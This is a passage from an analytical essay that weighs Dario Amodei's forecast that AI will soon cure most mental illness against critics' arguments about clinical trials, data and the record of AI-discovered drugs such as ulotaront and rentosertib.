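Rules may have done more damage at an earlier stage. John Cade could go from guinea pigs to patients with mania without asking a regulator, and that freedom gave doctors many chances to notice unexpected benefits. Easier first trials might restore some of those chances, though phase 1 usually enrols healthy volunteers, who can't show that a drug relieves depression. Foreign companies have been able to use Australia's notification system since the 1990s, yet new psychiatric mechanisms have remained rare.

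## What forecasters expect of AI, and what their critics reply

AI would have to do something different under each of the three explanations for the stall. If researchers know too little about the biology, AI would have to find better drug targets. If trials miss drugs that work, it would have to help choose patients and measure their symptoms. If rules and money are the obstacle, AI may not help much unless it produces drugs so good that regulators approve them easily. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring such large gains in biology that all three obstacles shrink within a few years.

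### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei assumes that what he calls powerful AI will exist and asks how much medical progress would follow in the next five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as a system that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and directs people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

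Amodei expects the effect of AI to fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding almost nothing. Extra intelligence does little for a project that is short of something else, just as hiring pilots does little for an air force that is short of planes. He lists five things that can run short, and the last column of the table adds examples from psychiatry.

| Limiting factor | What Amodei means | In psychiatry |
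|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | A typical pivotal trial treats each patient for six weeks |
| Need for data | Reasoning can't replace a missing measurement | No validated blood test or scan shows whether depression has improved |
| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are too tangled or chaotic to predict | Hundreds of genetic variants each change the risk of schizophrenia slightly |
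| Constraints from humans | Laws, ethics and habits slow things down | Regulators require proof of benefit and long-term safety data |
| Physical laws | Some limits are absolute, such as the speed of light | None that matters much here |

Most of these limits can loosen with time. A researcher today may have to wait months for the result of an animal study, but AI might later develop a cell model that makes the study unnecessary.

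Many biologists doubt that AI can do this, because software that analyses data can't make bad data good. Amodei replies that he means a different kind of AI, a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells robots or people to run them, and invents new ways to measure things.

### A century of progress in ten years

The size of Amodei's forecast depends on a small group of discoveries, most of them tools for measuring or changing living things. They include gene sequencing, the gene editor CRISPR, and optogenetics, which lets researchers switch on nerve cells with light. Amodei estimates that biology gets about one such discovery a year and that together they drive more than half of its progress. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. At ten times the current pace, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls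 the "compressed 21st century".

He gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the projects were small and looked unpromising at first. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He doesn't predict 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

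Progress speeds up tenfold only if the rest of medicine keeps up. If these discoveries supply half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the total rate rises 5.5-fold, and ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei thinks the rest mostly follows from the tools. That has not happened so far in psychiatry, where faster gene sequencing has yet to produce an approved drug.

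His evidence about talent is also open to question. The same names may recur because successful scientists get the money and staff for the next project. And psychiatry's major drug discoveries fit his pattern badly, since different doctors discovered the effects of lithium, chlorpromazine and iproniazid while looking for something else.

### Four routes to curing mental illness

Amodei expects AI to speed up work on mental illness along four routes:

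- **Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics.** AI would help invent drugs and trace the genetic causes of illness.
- **Measuring and changing nerve activity.** New tools would record what individual cells and circuits are doing and intervene in them.
- **Computational neuroscience.** Researchers would use what they have learned from building AI to work out what goes wrong in psychosis or mood disorders. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains.
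- **Behavioural treatment.** AI would help develop new therapies and act as a coach that helps patients stick to them.

He concludes that "most mental illness can probably be cured", including PTSD, depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Conditions that involve structural differences in the brain, as psychopathy may, could be harder to cure. He says all of this is guesswork that could easily be wrong, and that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. In neuroscience, he built probes to study small groups of nerve cells.

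Only the first route is mainly about drugs. Even if drug discovery stays slow, the forecast could still come true through therapy or brain stimulation, though it would lose one of its main supports.

Amodei assumes that scientists would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI, and he expects AI to fit that century of progress into a decade. For psychiatry, the first assumption is the weaker one. By the strict count used earlier, drugs for depression and schizophrenia gained three new mechanisms between 1960 and 2024. A century would add about five more at that pace, or about 50 at the pace since 2019. The three so far have led to treatments, not cures. Nobody knows which pace is the better guide, and a count of mechanisms doesn't measure how well the drugs would work.

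### Drugs that barely work

Amodei acknowledges that human trials could delay everything else. He attributes "a lot (though by no means all!)" of their slowness to the need to test drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, for example, adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so investigators need huge trials and regulators face close decisions. Trials and approval go faster when a drug works very well. The mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

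He therefore allows about one year to develop a drug from start to finish, and assumes that companies will develop many drugs at once and make a few attempts at each problem. AI might reduce the number of attempts by producing animal and cell models with higher predictive validity.

Trial-size calculations support part of this. By the earlier formula, a trial needs about 178 patients per group to detect an effect size of 0.3, but only about 20 to detect one of 0.9. A company can recruit 40 patients for a two-group trial much faster than 356. However well the drug worked, the company would still need the long-term safety data described earlier, which include 100 people treated for a full year. While that requirement stands, a psychiatric drug for long-term use can't get from its first human dose to approval in a year.

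Teslo quotes Amodei as predicting in a 2026 interview that clinical trials will take one year. In the official transcript of the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, gives that figure, saying "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". He did make the one-year estimate, but in his 2024 essay.

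In the same interview he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them, and that the approval pipeline would "get jammed up". He wants regulators to drop some of the requirements they designed for weak drugs with serious side effects. Teslo also wants regulatory reform, so the two disagree less about policy than about what AI can do without that reform.

### Dates and probabilities

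Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the odds of its arrival at about 50/50 within one to three years and 95% to 99% within ten. If it arrived in early 2029, the compressed century would end between 2034 and 2039.

He later gave dates without that condition. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). That sets a deadline of November 2036. Even if the cures took only five years, the shortest time he allows, powerful AI would have to arrive by late 2031.

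Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which Constantin quotes. They wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Mental illness is not on that list. Amodei had an obvious interest in a bold forecast while he was selling shares, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour as saying it reeked "of desperation". But Amodei had published the forecast and his reasoning two years before the share sale.

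Leaders of other AI companies have made similar predictions. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. In April 2025 he told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He also said AI might cut the time to design a drug "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". VentureBeat quotes a vaguer line from the same interview, "one day maybe we can cure all disease". Fortune (February 2026) gave his timeline for a broader AI "renaissance" as 15 years.

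Hassabis compared those weeks with an average of ten years per drug. Companies spend most of that time on human trials, which faster design would not shorten.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months. This prediction is so broad that almost any good result in those fields would fulfill it.

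Drug companies expect less. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, wants to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, which would still be far short of Amodei's tenfold gain. He said AI is already helping, but "this isn't solved in a day by AI", according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

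None of these forecasts gives a probability that AI will cure a particular disease by a particular year. Amodei gives odds only for the arrival of powerful AI. If schizophrenia is still common in 2036, he could say that powerful AI came late, or that the cure exists but has not yet reached everyone. In the podcast he pointed out that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public, and that polio survives in some places after 50 years of vaccination.

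### Seven years of human testing

Critics responded quickly to the November video. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, calls curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, drug executives and doctors objected that AI can't bypass trials and approvals.

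According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review judged it impossible to cure humanity's ills within a decade because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing.

With seven years of testing, a drug that enters human trials by 2029 could still reach patients by 2036. But that schedule leaves no time for a second attempt that learns from the first, and Amodei counts on a few attempts. In psychiatry the first attempt usually fails, even when the early results look good. His forecast therefore depends on AI shortening the testing or choosing drugs so well that the first attempt succeeds.

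### A likely success can still be slow

Teslo, who co-founded a project called Clinical Trial Abundance, argues that Amodei mixes up a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs would mean fewer failed trials, but each trial could take as long as before, because researchers would still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for people's bodies to respond. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites, for example, takes time however good the drug is.

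One reply is that trials would become a formality if AI could make drugs almost certain to work. Teslo thinks that misunderstands what trials are for. Companies run small early trials mainly to learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, and large phase 3 trials mainly to confirm that the drug works and is safe. AI can't get close to certainty without data from many more early trials. Even a drug that everyone expects to work has to show a benefit on some endpoint, which can take years in a slow disease.

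Her main example is osteoporosis, where phase 3 trials usually succeed because the rat model is so good. The trials are still long because investigators have to wait for people to break bones.

For example, suppose that 2 in 100 women on placebo have a fracture each year, and that a perfect drug prevents all fractures. A one-year trial with 100 women per group would record about two fractures on placebo and none on the drug, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, the trial would need six fractures on placebo, which would be expected in a year with 300 women per group.

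But a one-year trial of 600 women is much smaller and shorter than the trials companies actually run, which enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for several years. Osteoporosis drugs are likely to succeed, but they don't prevent every fracture, and Amodei's argument is about drugs with very large benefits. Teslo's example shows that a drug with a high chance of success can still need a long trial, but not that a drug with a huge effect would.

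Osteoporosis also differs from most psychiatric illness. People with depression or schizophrenia have symptoms when they enter a trial, so investigators can look for improvement within weeks. They wait as long as osteoporosis researchers only when they test whether a drug prevents illness or relapse. Human testing of a new psychiatric drug still typically takes about six years, much of it spent on the practical work that Teslo expects AI to shorten least. She thinks AI can already help a little by drafting documents, choosing trial sites and matching patients to trials.

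Surrogate endpoints could shorten the wait for results, and AI might help find them. Teslo expects institutions to be slower than the science here too. The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Different companies held the trial data, and none had much reason to pay for a measure that its competitors could use for free. The regulatory process was also long and unclear. Psychiatry would face the same problems even if AI found a good biomarker for depression.

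Teslo expects that if AI supplies better drugs but trials stay slow, investors will favour diseases with quick endpoints, such as cancer. Treatments for acute depression or psychosis might then do fairly well at attracting investment, while drugs to prevent schizophrenia would do badly.

### Plenty of candidates, too little human data

Other critics doubt that companies were ever short of drug candidates. Scannell and Bosley's history of drug research supports them, since it shows that output per dollar fell while chemists made more and more compounds. Psychiatry also had plenty of compounds to test, including 12 that targeted a single enzyme, PDE10A.

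Patel put a version of this to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei agreed. His forecast depends on AI picking better drugs, and a rough calculation shows how much better. The FDA approved 22 psychiatric drugs or new uses from 2012 to 2024, or about 1.7 a year. If 7% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, reaching ten times that rate, or 17 a year, would require companies to start trials of about 240 drugs a year, up from about 24 now, and find patients for all of them. If 70% won approval, 24 a year would be enough. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates without improving their quality, it would cause the jam that Amodei fears.

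AI needs data about what drugs do in people to pick better drugs. Teslo points out that most AI systems in drug development learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes. This is a severe limitation in psychiatry. For example, a system trained on the forced swim test would learn to predict how long rats swim, rather than whether a drug treats depression in people. Better human data would have to come from trials, so the systems can improve no faster than trials produce that data.

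Amodei accepts much of this. He lists data among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, and thinks biology lacks clean data more than it lacks data in general. He compares the problem to particle physics, where theorists can't choose between their theories until someone builds a bigger accelerator. He hopes AI will invent biology's equivalent of the accelerator, such as better ways to measure what happens in living brains. Researchers would still have to try those tools on people, though a brain measurement might give an answer sooner than a full drug trial.

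### Why mathematics moved first

The critics' case no longer depends on AI being weak. In early 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the best engineers he knew had handed it almost all their coding. By December it had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so it now meets at least the part of Amodei's definition that requires proving unsolved theorems.

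Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can test each step without data from the outside world. AI agents can try thousands of approaches within days and keep one that works.

A computer has no set of rules for determining whether a molecule will relieve depression. Investigators have to give it to people, wait for weeks and compare the average scores of two groups, and chance may still mislead them. In the terms of the earlier table, a proof checker has a predictive validity of 1 and costs almost nothing to use, so a bigger search is very useful. In psychiatry, the cheap tests don't reliably predict whether a drug will work, and a good test requires a trial in patients.

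### Where the two sides part

Amodei and his critics agree that trials are too slow and that weak drugs are part of the reason. They disagree on four questions that psychiatry's record can help answer:

1. Can AI find targets and molecules that work in patients? Amodei expects it to reason its way to much better drugs. His critics think it will repeat the old failures until it has more human data.
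2. Can biomarkers and machine learning show who will respond to a drug? Amodei is counting on better measurement. Teslo's account of bone density suggests that even a good measure may wait years for acceptance.
3. Do drugs with large effects get through trials and regulators quickly? If they don't, Amodei's one-year estimate fails even for the drugs he has in mind.
4. How much time could AI take out of development? The answer depends on how many of the years go to work that AI can do, and how many to finding patients, treating them and waiting.

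## Can AI find targets and molecules that work in patients?

Drug discovery involves three tasks: choosing a target, designing a molecule that acts on it, and predicting what the molecule will do in people. AI is already useful for design. But aprepitant, iclepertin and many other failed psychiatric drugs were well-designed molecules that did too little for patients, so the field needs more help with choosing targets and predicting effects in people.

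To choose a target, researchers use software that ranks genes by how likely they are to contribute to the disease. The software works from patient data, such as gene sequences or measurements of which genes are active in diseased tissue. Another method builds a network of known links between genes, diseases and drugs, and predicts links that nobody has reported. According to *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026), BenevolentAI and AstraZeneca began working together in 2019 to look for targets in kidney disease and lung scarring this way.

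Designing a molecule often starts with the target's shape, which AlphaFold and similar systems can predict. A docking program tries to fit millions of virtual molecules into the pocket where a drug would bind, and chemists make and test a few of the best fits. In generative chemistry, a model trained on known molecules proposes new ones. Researchers score these for predicted potency and safety, and use the scores to guide the next round of proposals.

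Predicting a molecule's effect in people is the hardest task. Software can estimate whether the body will absorb a molecule and whether it is likely to be toxic, because chemists have plenty of data on both. Data on what relieves psychosis or depression is far scarcer, and much of it comes from drugs that share a few mechanisms.

### New molecules for familiar receptors

Docking has worked well at receptors that matter in psychiatry. Kaplan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) docked 75 million virtual molecules to the serotonin 2A receptor, the main target of psychedelics. They made 17 of them and improved the most promising. Two of the resulting compounds acted like antidepressants in mouse tests without causing the head twitches typical of psychedelics.

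Two years later, in *Science Advances*, Díaz-Holguín and colleagues looked for molecules that activate TAAR1, a receptor that influences dopamine signalling. They docked more than 16 million compounds to AlphaFold's predicted structure and to models built by an older method, which infers a protein's shape from the shapes of related proteins. Of the 30 compounds they tested from the AlphaFold search, 60% activated the receptor, more than twice the rate for the older method. One compound had antipsychotic-like effects in normal mice but not in mice that lacked TAAR1, so it was acting through the intended target.

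People chose the target in both studies, and the evidence of benefit came from mice. Two drugs that activate TAAR1 have failed in schizophrenia trials, so it now looks like a doubtful target, even with a better method of finding drugs for it.

The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials was DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exscientia, a British AI company, designed it with the Japanese company now called Sumitomo Pharma. The University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020) reports that the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. Phase 1 began in Japan in January 2020.

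Sumitomo ended the project about two years later. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the drug failed to meet the study's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, however, calls its safety profile favourable and points out that companies often drop drugs for commercial reasons. DSP-1181 never went beyond phase 1, so nobody learned whether it relieves obsessive-compulsive disorder.

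DSP-1181 resembles older drugs in both its target and its chemistry. It activates the serotonin 1A receptor, as does buspirone, an anxiety drug used since the 1980s. The companies had not disclosed DSP-1181's exact structure, so CAS, which catalogues chemical compounds, examined the patents in *AI drug discovery*. All three molecules claimed in one patent have the same basic shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1967. CAS concluded that human chemists would probably have found them too. AI seems to have saved time in a part of chemistry that people already knew well.

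The same partnership produced two more psychiatric drugs, and Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026) still listed both in May 2026:

- DSP-0038, for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, blocks the serotonin 2A receptor and activates the 1A receptor.
- DSP-2342, for which the company has not settled on a use, blocks the serotonin 2A and 7 receptors.

Neither is meant to block dopamine D2 receptors, but serotonin 2A is a familiar target. Pimavanserin and most atypical antipsychotics already act on it. DSP-0038 has also progressed slowly. It entered phase 1 in 2021, and Sumitomo Pharma's *Development Pipeline* (2025) shows it still there four years later, which is longer than the three and a half years that AI was supposed to have saved on DSP-1181.

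By a loose definition, AI has already produced an approved psychiatric drug. BioXcel Therapeutics credits its AI with identifying dexmedetomidine, a sedative already used in hospitals, as a treatment for agitation in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. Doctors already knew the drug calmed people, so this was a much easier prediction than one about a new mechanism.

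### Ulotaront and the filmed mice

Ulotaront is a harder test of AI, because it had an unfamiliar mechanism and reached phase 3. The American company PsychoGenics helped find it with SmartCube, a system that films mice and analyses their behaviour with software. According to PsychoGenics' *High-Throughput Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, each session yields millions of data points per mouse, which the software reduces to about 2,000 features. PsychoGenics gave mice marketed psychiatric drugs and trained the software to recognise the behaviour that each class of drug produces. When a mouse receives a new compound, the software estimates which class's effects the mouse's behaviour most resembles, even if nobody knows what the compound acts on.

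PsychoGenics presents this as a systematic version of the chance observations of the 1950s. *High-throughput analysis of behavior for drug discovery*, a paper by the company's researchers, argues that 7 of the 8 first-in-class drugs for the brain and nervous system approved between 1999 and 2008 were found by searching for an effect, and only one by starting with a target.

But the doctors of the 1950s were watching patients, while SmartCube's software learned what existing drugs do to mice. It therefore has the weakness of older animal tests, which tend to find drugs that work like existing ones. PsychoGenics' partner Sunovion, a subsidiary of Sumitomo, tried to get around this. *Unlocking the secrets of trace amine-associated receptor 1 agonists* describes how researchers looked for compounds that made mice behave as if they had taken an antipsychotic, and also checked that ulotaront did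 not act on the D2 or serotonin 2A receptors. Ulotaront instead activates TAAR1 and the serotonin 1A receptor.

The phase 2 trial enrolled 245 patients with acute schizophrenia and went well. The FDA gave ulotaront breakthrough designation, and before the phase 3 results an article in Psychiatric Times suggested that the drug might soon supply the most convincing evidence for this way of finding drugs. In July 2023 both phase 3 trials, DIAMOND 1 and DIAMOND 2, failed. Hsu, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory of efficacy and safety across ulotaront dose levels in schizophrenia*, give the average improvements in PANSS points:

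| Trial and daily dose | Placebo | Ulotaront | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, 50 or 75 mg | 9.7 | 17.2 | 7.5 |
| DIAMOND 1, 50 mg | 19.3 | 16.9 | −2.4 |
| DIAMOND 1, 75 mg | 19.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND 2, 75 mg | 14.3 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| DIAMOND 2, 100 mg | 14.3 | 18.1 | 3.8 |

Hsu and colleagues mark the last result as statistically significant, but Fierce Biotech's *Sumitomo-Otsuka schizophrenia drug flunks pair of phase 3 trials* reports that no dose beat placebo. A trial that tests two doses usually has to meet a stricter significance threshold for each, which may explain the discrepancy.

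### Did placebo hide the benefit?

Sumitomo's chief executive said that a high placebo response might have masked the drug's effect, and the company linked that response to COVID-19 in a statement quoted by Psychiatric Times (2023). The trial results give this explanation some support, because patients on ulotaront improved about as much in phase 3 as in phase 2, while the placebo groups improved far more. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonism for psychosis* (Siafis, Chiocchia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the pandemic made it harder to recruit suitable patients. It cites an analysis of people who enrolled before the pandemic, in whom the drug worked about as well as in phase 2. But researchers did that analysis after they knew the overall results, when it is easy to find a favourable subgroup.

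The phase 2 trial may have been the unusual one. *New and emerging treatments for schizophrenia* notes that the trial's placebo response was lower than in other recent antipsychotic trials. The trial's patients were also younger, with an age limit of 40 instead of 65.

The size of the phase 3 trials also counts against the masking theory. With about 150 patients per group, and a standard deviation of about 20 points if these trials resembled other recent ones, each comparison had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points. None of the four found a significant difference. Either the drug's real effect was smaller than the phase 2 result, or something about the later trials hid most of it. A group on an established antipsychotic would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but neither DIAMOND trial included one.

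Roche's ralmitaront, the other TAAR1 drug to reach patients with schizophrenia, was compared with both placebo and risperidone in a trial of 287 patients. It failed to beat placebo and did clearly worse than risperidone, by an effect size of 0.53. This result counts against TAAR1 as a target, but it doesn't show whether ulotaront works. *Overview of Novel Antipsychotic Drugs* reports that ralmitaront activates TAAR1 less strongly than ulotaront does and doesn't activate the serotonin 1A receptor.

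Siafis and colleagues pooled four trials of the two drugs, with 1,291 patients, and found an effect size of 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.34). Effect sizes for licensed antipsychotics range from 0.24 to 0.89. When Hsu and colleagues pooled the ulotaront trials alone, the estimated effect rose with the dose, to 0.23 at 100 mg, and they recommend testing higher doses. But only one group, of 154 patients, took 100 mg. Siafis and colleagues found no sign that higher doses of ulotaront worked better in rodents, up to the equivalent of roughly 75 to 150 mg a day in people.

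Animal studies had led researchers to expect much more. Across 41 experiments, TAAR1 drugs reduced rodents' hyperactivity with an average effect size of 1.01, nearly seven times the figure in patients. In the seven experiments that compared them with existing antipsychotics, the TAAR1 drugs did worse by 0.62, although the confidence interval just included zero. The rodent experiments greatly overestimated how well the new drugs would work in patients, but they may have ranked them correctly against the old ones, and the ranking matters more for choosing between candidates.

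Otsuka, which took over the rights to ulotaront, is testing the drug again. Psych Congress' *Trial in Progress* (2025) describes a new phase 3 trial of about 522 patients in the United States and Japan, who take 75 mg, 100 mg or placebo for six weeks. Patients must have responded to an antipsychotic before, which should exclude people whose symptoms no drug would relieve. With about 174 patients per group, the trial is likely to detect a difference of 7.5 points, but has only about a 40% chance of detecting the 3.8 points seen at 100 mg in DIAMOND 2. No group takes an established drug, so if the trial fails with a high placebo response, it will again be unclear whether ulotaront doesn't work or the trial couldn't detect its effect.

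### Success rates across medicine

Other fields have more trial results, though still few. The most cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 75 of the companies' drugs had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (87.5%), as did four of the ten with phase 2 results.

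The American biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners compiled success rates for all drugs from 2011 to 2020, which were 52.0% in phase 1 and 28.9% in phase 2. If AI-discovered drugs succeeded at these rates, the chance of 21 or more successes out of 24 in phase 1 would be less than one in a thousand, and the chance of four or more out of ten in phase 2 would be about one in three. The phase 1 advantage therefore needs an explanation other than luck, but the phase 2 result is compatible with no advantage.

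One explanation is that AI designs better molecules. Passing phase 1 depends mainly on the molecule's properties, while passing phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the two rates this way and concludes that AI does not yet reduce the risk that the target is wrong. For example, BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but failed to relieve itching or inflammation.

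Part of the phase 1 advantage may have causes other than AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where unexpected problems are less common. The advantage also depends on what was counted. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had chosen. About half of the trials were in cancer. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many of the results came from the companies' own announcements, which may leave out failures.

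The newest count, presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting, is larger. It includes 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. These figures measure completion rather than success, so they can't update the earlier success rates. Other trackers use their own definitions and count more than 170 programmes.

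The table shows how much a higher phase 1 success rate would raise a drug's overall chance of approval. It multiplies the success rates at each step, keeping the all-drug figures for phase 3 (57.8%) and for the approval application (90.6%).

| Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 52.0% (all drugs) | 28.9% (all drugs) | 7.9% |
| 87.5% (AI-discovered drugs) | 28.9% | 13.2% |
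| 100% | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| 87.5% | 40% (AI-discovered drugs) | 18.3% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 36.7% |

Even if every drug passed phase 1, only about 15% would reach approval. That would roughly double the output of the same number of trials, which is valuable but far from the tenfold increase Amodei forecasts. The larger gains have to come from phase 2, through better targets and better predictions about patients.

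Amodei could fairly reply that all these results come from older AI. PsychoGenics was filming mice years before today's large models existed, and the companies in the 2026 count took a median of 6.5 years from founding to first phase 1 trial. Drugs designed with the systems of 2026 will not have phase 2 results for some time. So far, earlier, narrower AI has improved chemistry without clearly improving the choice of targets. Much stronger AI could do better, but these results provide no evidence that it will.

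### Targets that AI chose

The drug rentosertib is the best evidence that AI can pick a good target. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the company's software analysed data from patients' tissue and identified TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had been targeting in this disease. It then generated and refined molecules to inhibit TNIK. The work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years.

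*Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which higher doses worked better. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The trial split its patients among four groups, so this comparison includes fewer than 40 people. In psychiatry, many early results from comparisons this small have not held up in later trials.

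IntuitionLabs reports that Insilico announced and registered a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July 2026. The trial is due to enrol about 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. Rentosertib is further along than any other drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule. An asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines entered phase 3 earlier, in December 2025, but it acts on a target that an approved drug already blocks.

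Psychiatry can't easily copy this method. Surgeons can take lung tissue from living patients, and it shows the scarring that doctors want to stop. Researchers usually get brain tissue only after death, often after decades of illness and medication, and it contains no obvious equivalent of a scar. Depression trials also rely on interviews to assess symptoms, whereas lung trials can measure how many litres of air a patient breathes out.

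Verge Genomics tried a similar approach for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Its software analysed tissue from people with ALS, and the company developed a drug, VRG50635, for a target it found there. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug missed its efficacy endpoint in an early trial. A blood marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling. Pathologists can see which cells ALS has destroyed, so choosing a target for it should be easier than for depression.

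Newer systems use large language models to read the scientific literature, propose a hypothesis and plan the experiments. Two demonstrations in 2025 show what researchers have tested and how:

- Google's AI co-scientist suggested existing drugs for a form of leukaemia, which researchers tested in cancer cells, and targets for liver scarring, which they tested in small clusters of human liver tissue.
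- Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed ripasudil, an eye drug approved in Japan for glaucoma, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration. Researchers tested it in cultured retinal cells.

In each case the AI made a useful suggestion that a quick laboratory test supported. But the tests were in cells, and for those diseases researchers know what healthy cells should be doing. For most psychiatric disorders, they don't know which fault in a cell to correct. An AI system could propose a hundred targets for depression in an afternoon, and researchers would have no reliable way to choose among them in the laboratory.

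### Human brain cells and better measurements

Amodei responds that AI will help build that missing test, through better cell models and new tools for measuring brain activity. If it succeeded, its speed at designing molecules would matter much more.

Brain organoids are the leading candidate for a new model. Biologists take skin or blood cells from a patient, turn them into stem cells and grow these into small clusters of brain tissue. An organoid has the patient's own genes, including the hundreds of variants that no mouse model combines. But it resembles a fetal brain more than an adult one, lacks most of the connections between regions, and has no behaviour or mood. Hyman's objection that such clusters "are not brains" applies most strongly to illnesses that doctors define by what patients feel.

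Organoids have been most useful where a single mutation causes the illness. Timothy syndrome, a very rare disorder that often includes autism and epilepsy, results from a mutation in a gene for a calcium channel. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a short strand of synthetic genetic material corrected the channel's behaviour in human organoids, including some transplanted into the brains of rats. This is a strong reason to test the treatment in patients, which the paper did not do. Most of the genetic risk for schizophrenia comes from many variants with small effects, so researchers would not know which change in an organoid counts as a cure.

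The closest researchers have come to a successful prediction is with lithium. In 2015 Mertens and colleagues grew nerve cells from six people with bipolar disorder and found that the cells fired too readily. Lithium reduced this excess firing only in cells from patients it had helped. The finding suggests that cultured cells can reflect how a drug will work in a person. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers already knew how each patient had responded. Lithium treatment also dates from 1949, and predicting whether a new mechanism will work is a different and harder problem.

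Tools for recording brain activity have also improved, and they have begun to track how patients with depression are doing. In 2023 Alagapan and colleagues studied ten people being treated for severe depression with electrodes implanted in their brains. They used machine learning to find a pattern in the recordings that distinguished illness from stable recovery. In one patient who relapsed, the pattern changed about a month before the symptoms returned. An objective signal like this could make trials much more sensitive. But so far measuring it requires brain surgery, and it tracks people already in treatment without showing which molecule to make.

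Researchers could test a new model on drugs whose results in patients they already know. A useful model of schizophrenia would rank risperidone and xanomeline above pomaglumetad, ralmitaront and most of the PDE10A inhibitors. There are plenty of failures to test against but very few independent successes. Dozens of antipsychotics work by blocking D2 receptors, so a model that recognises all of them has passed only one test.

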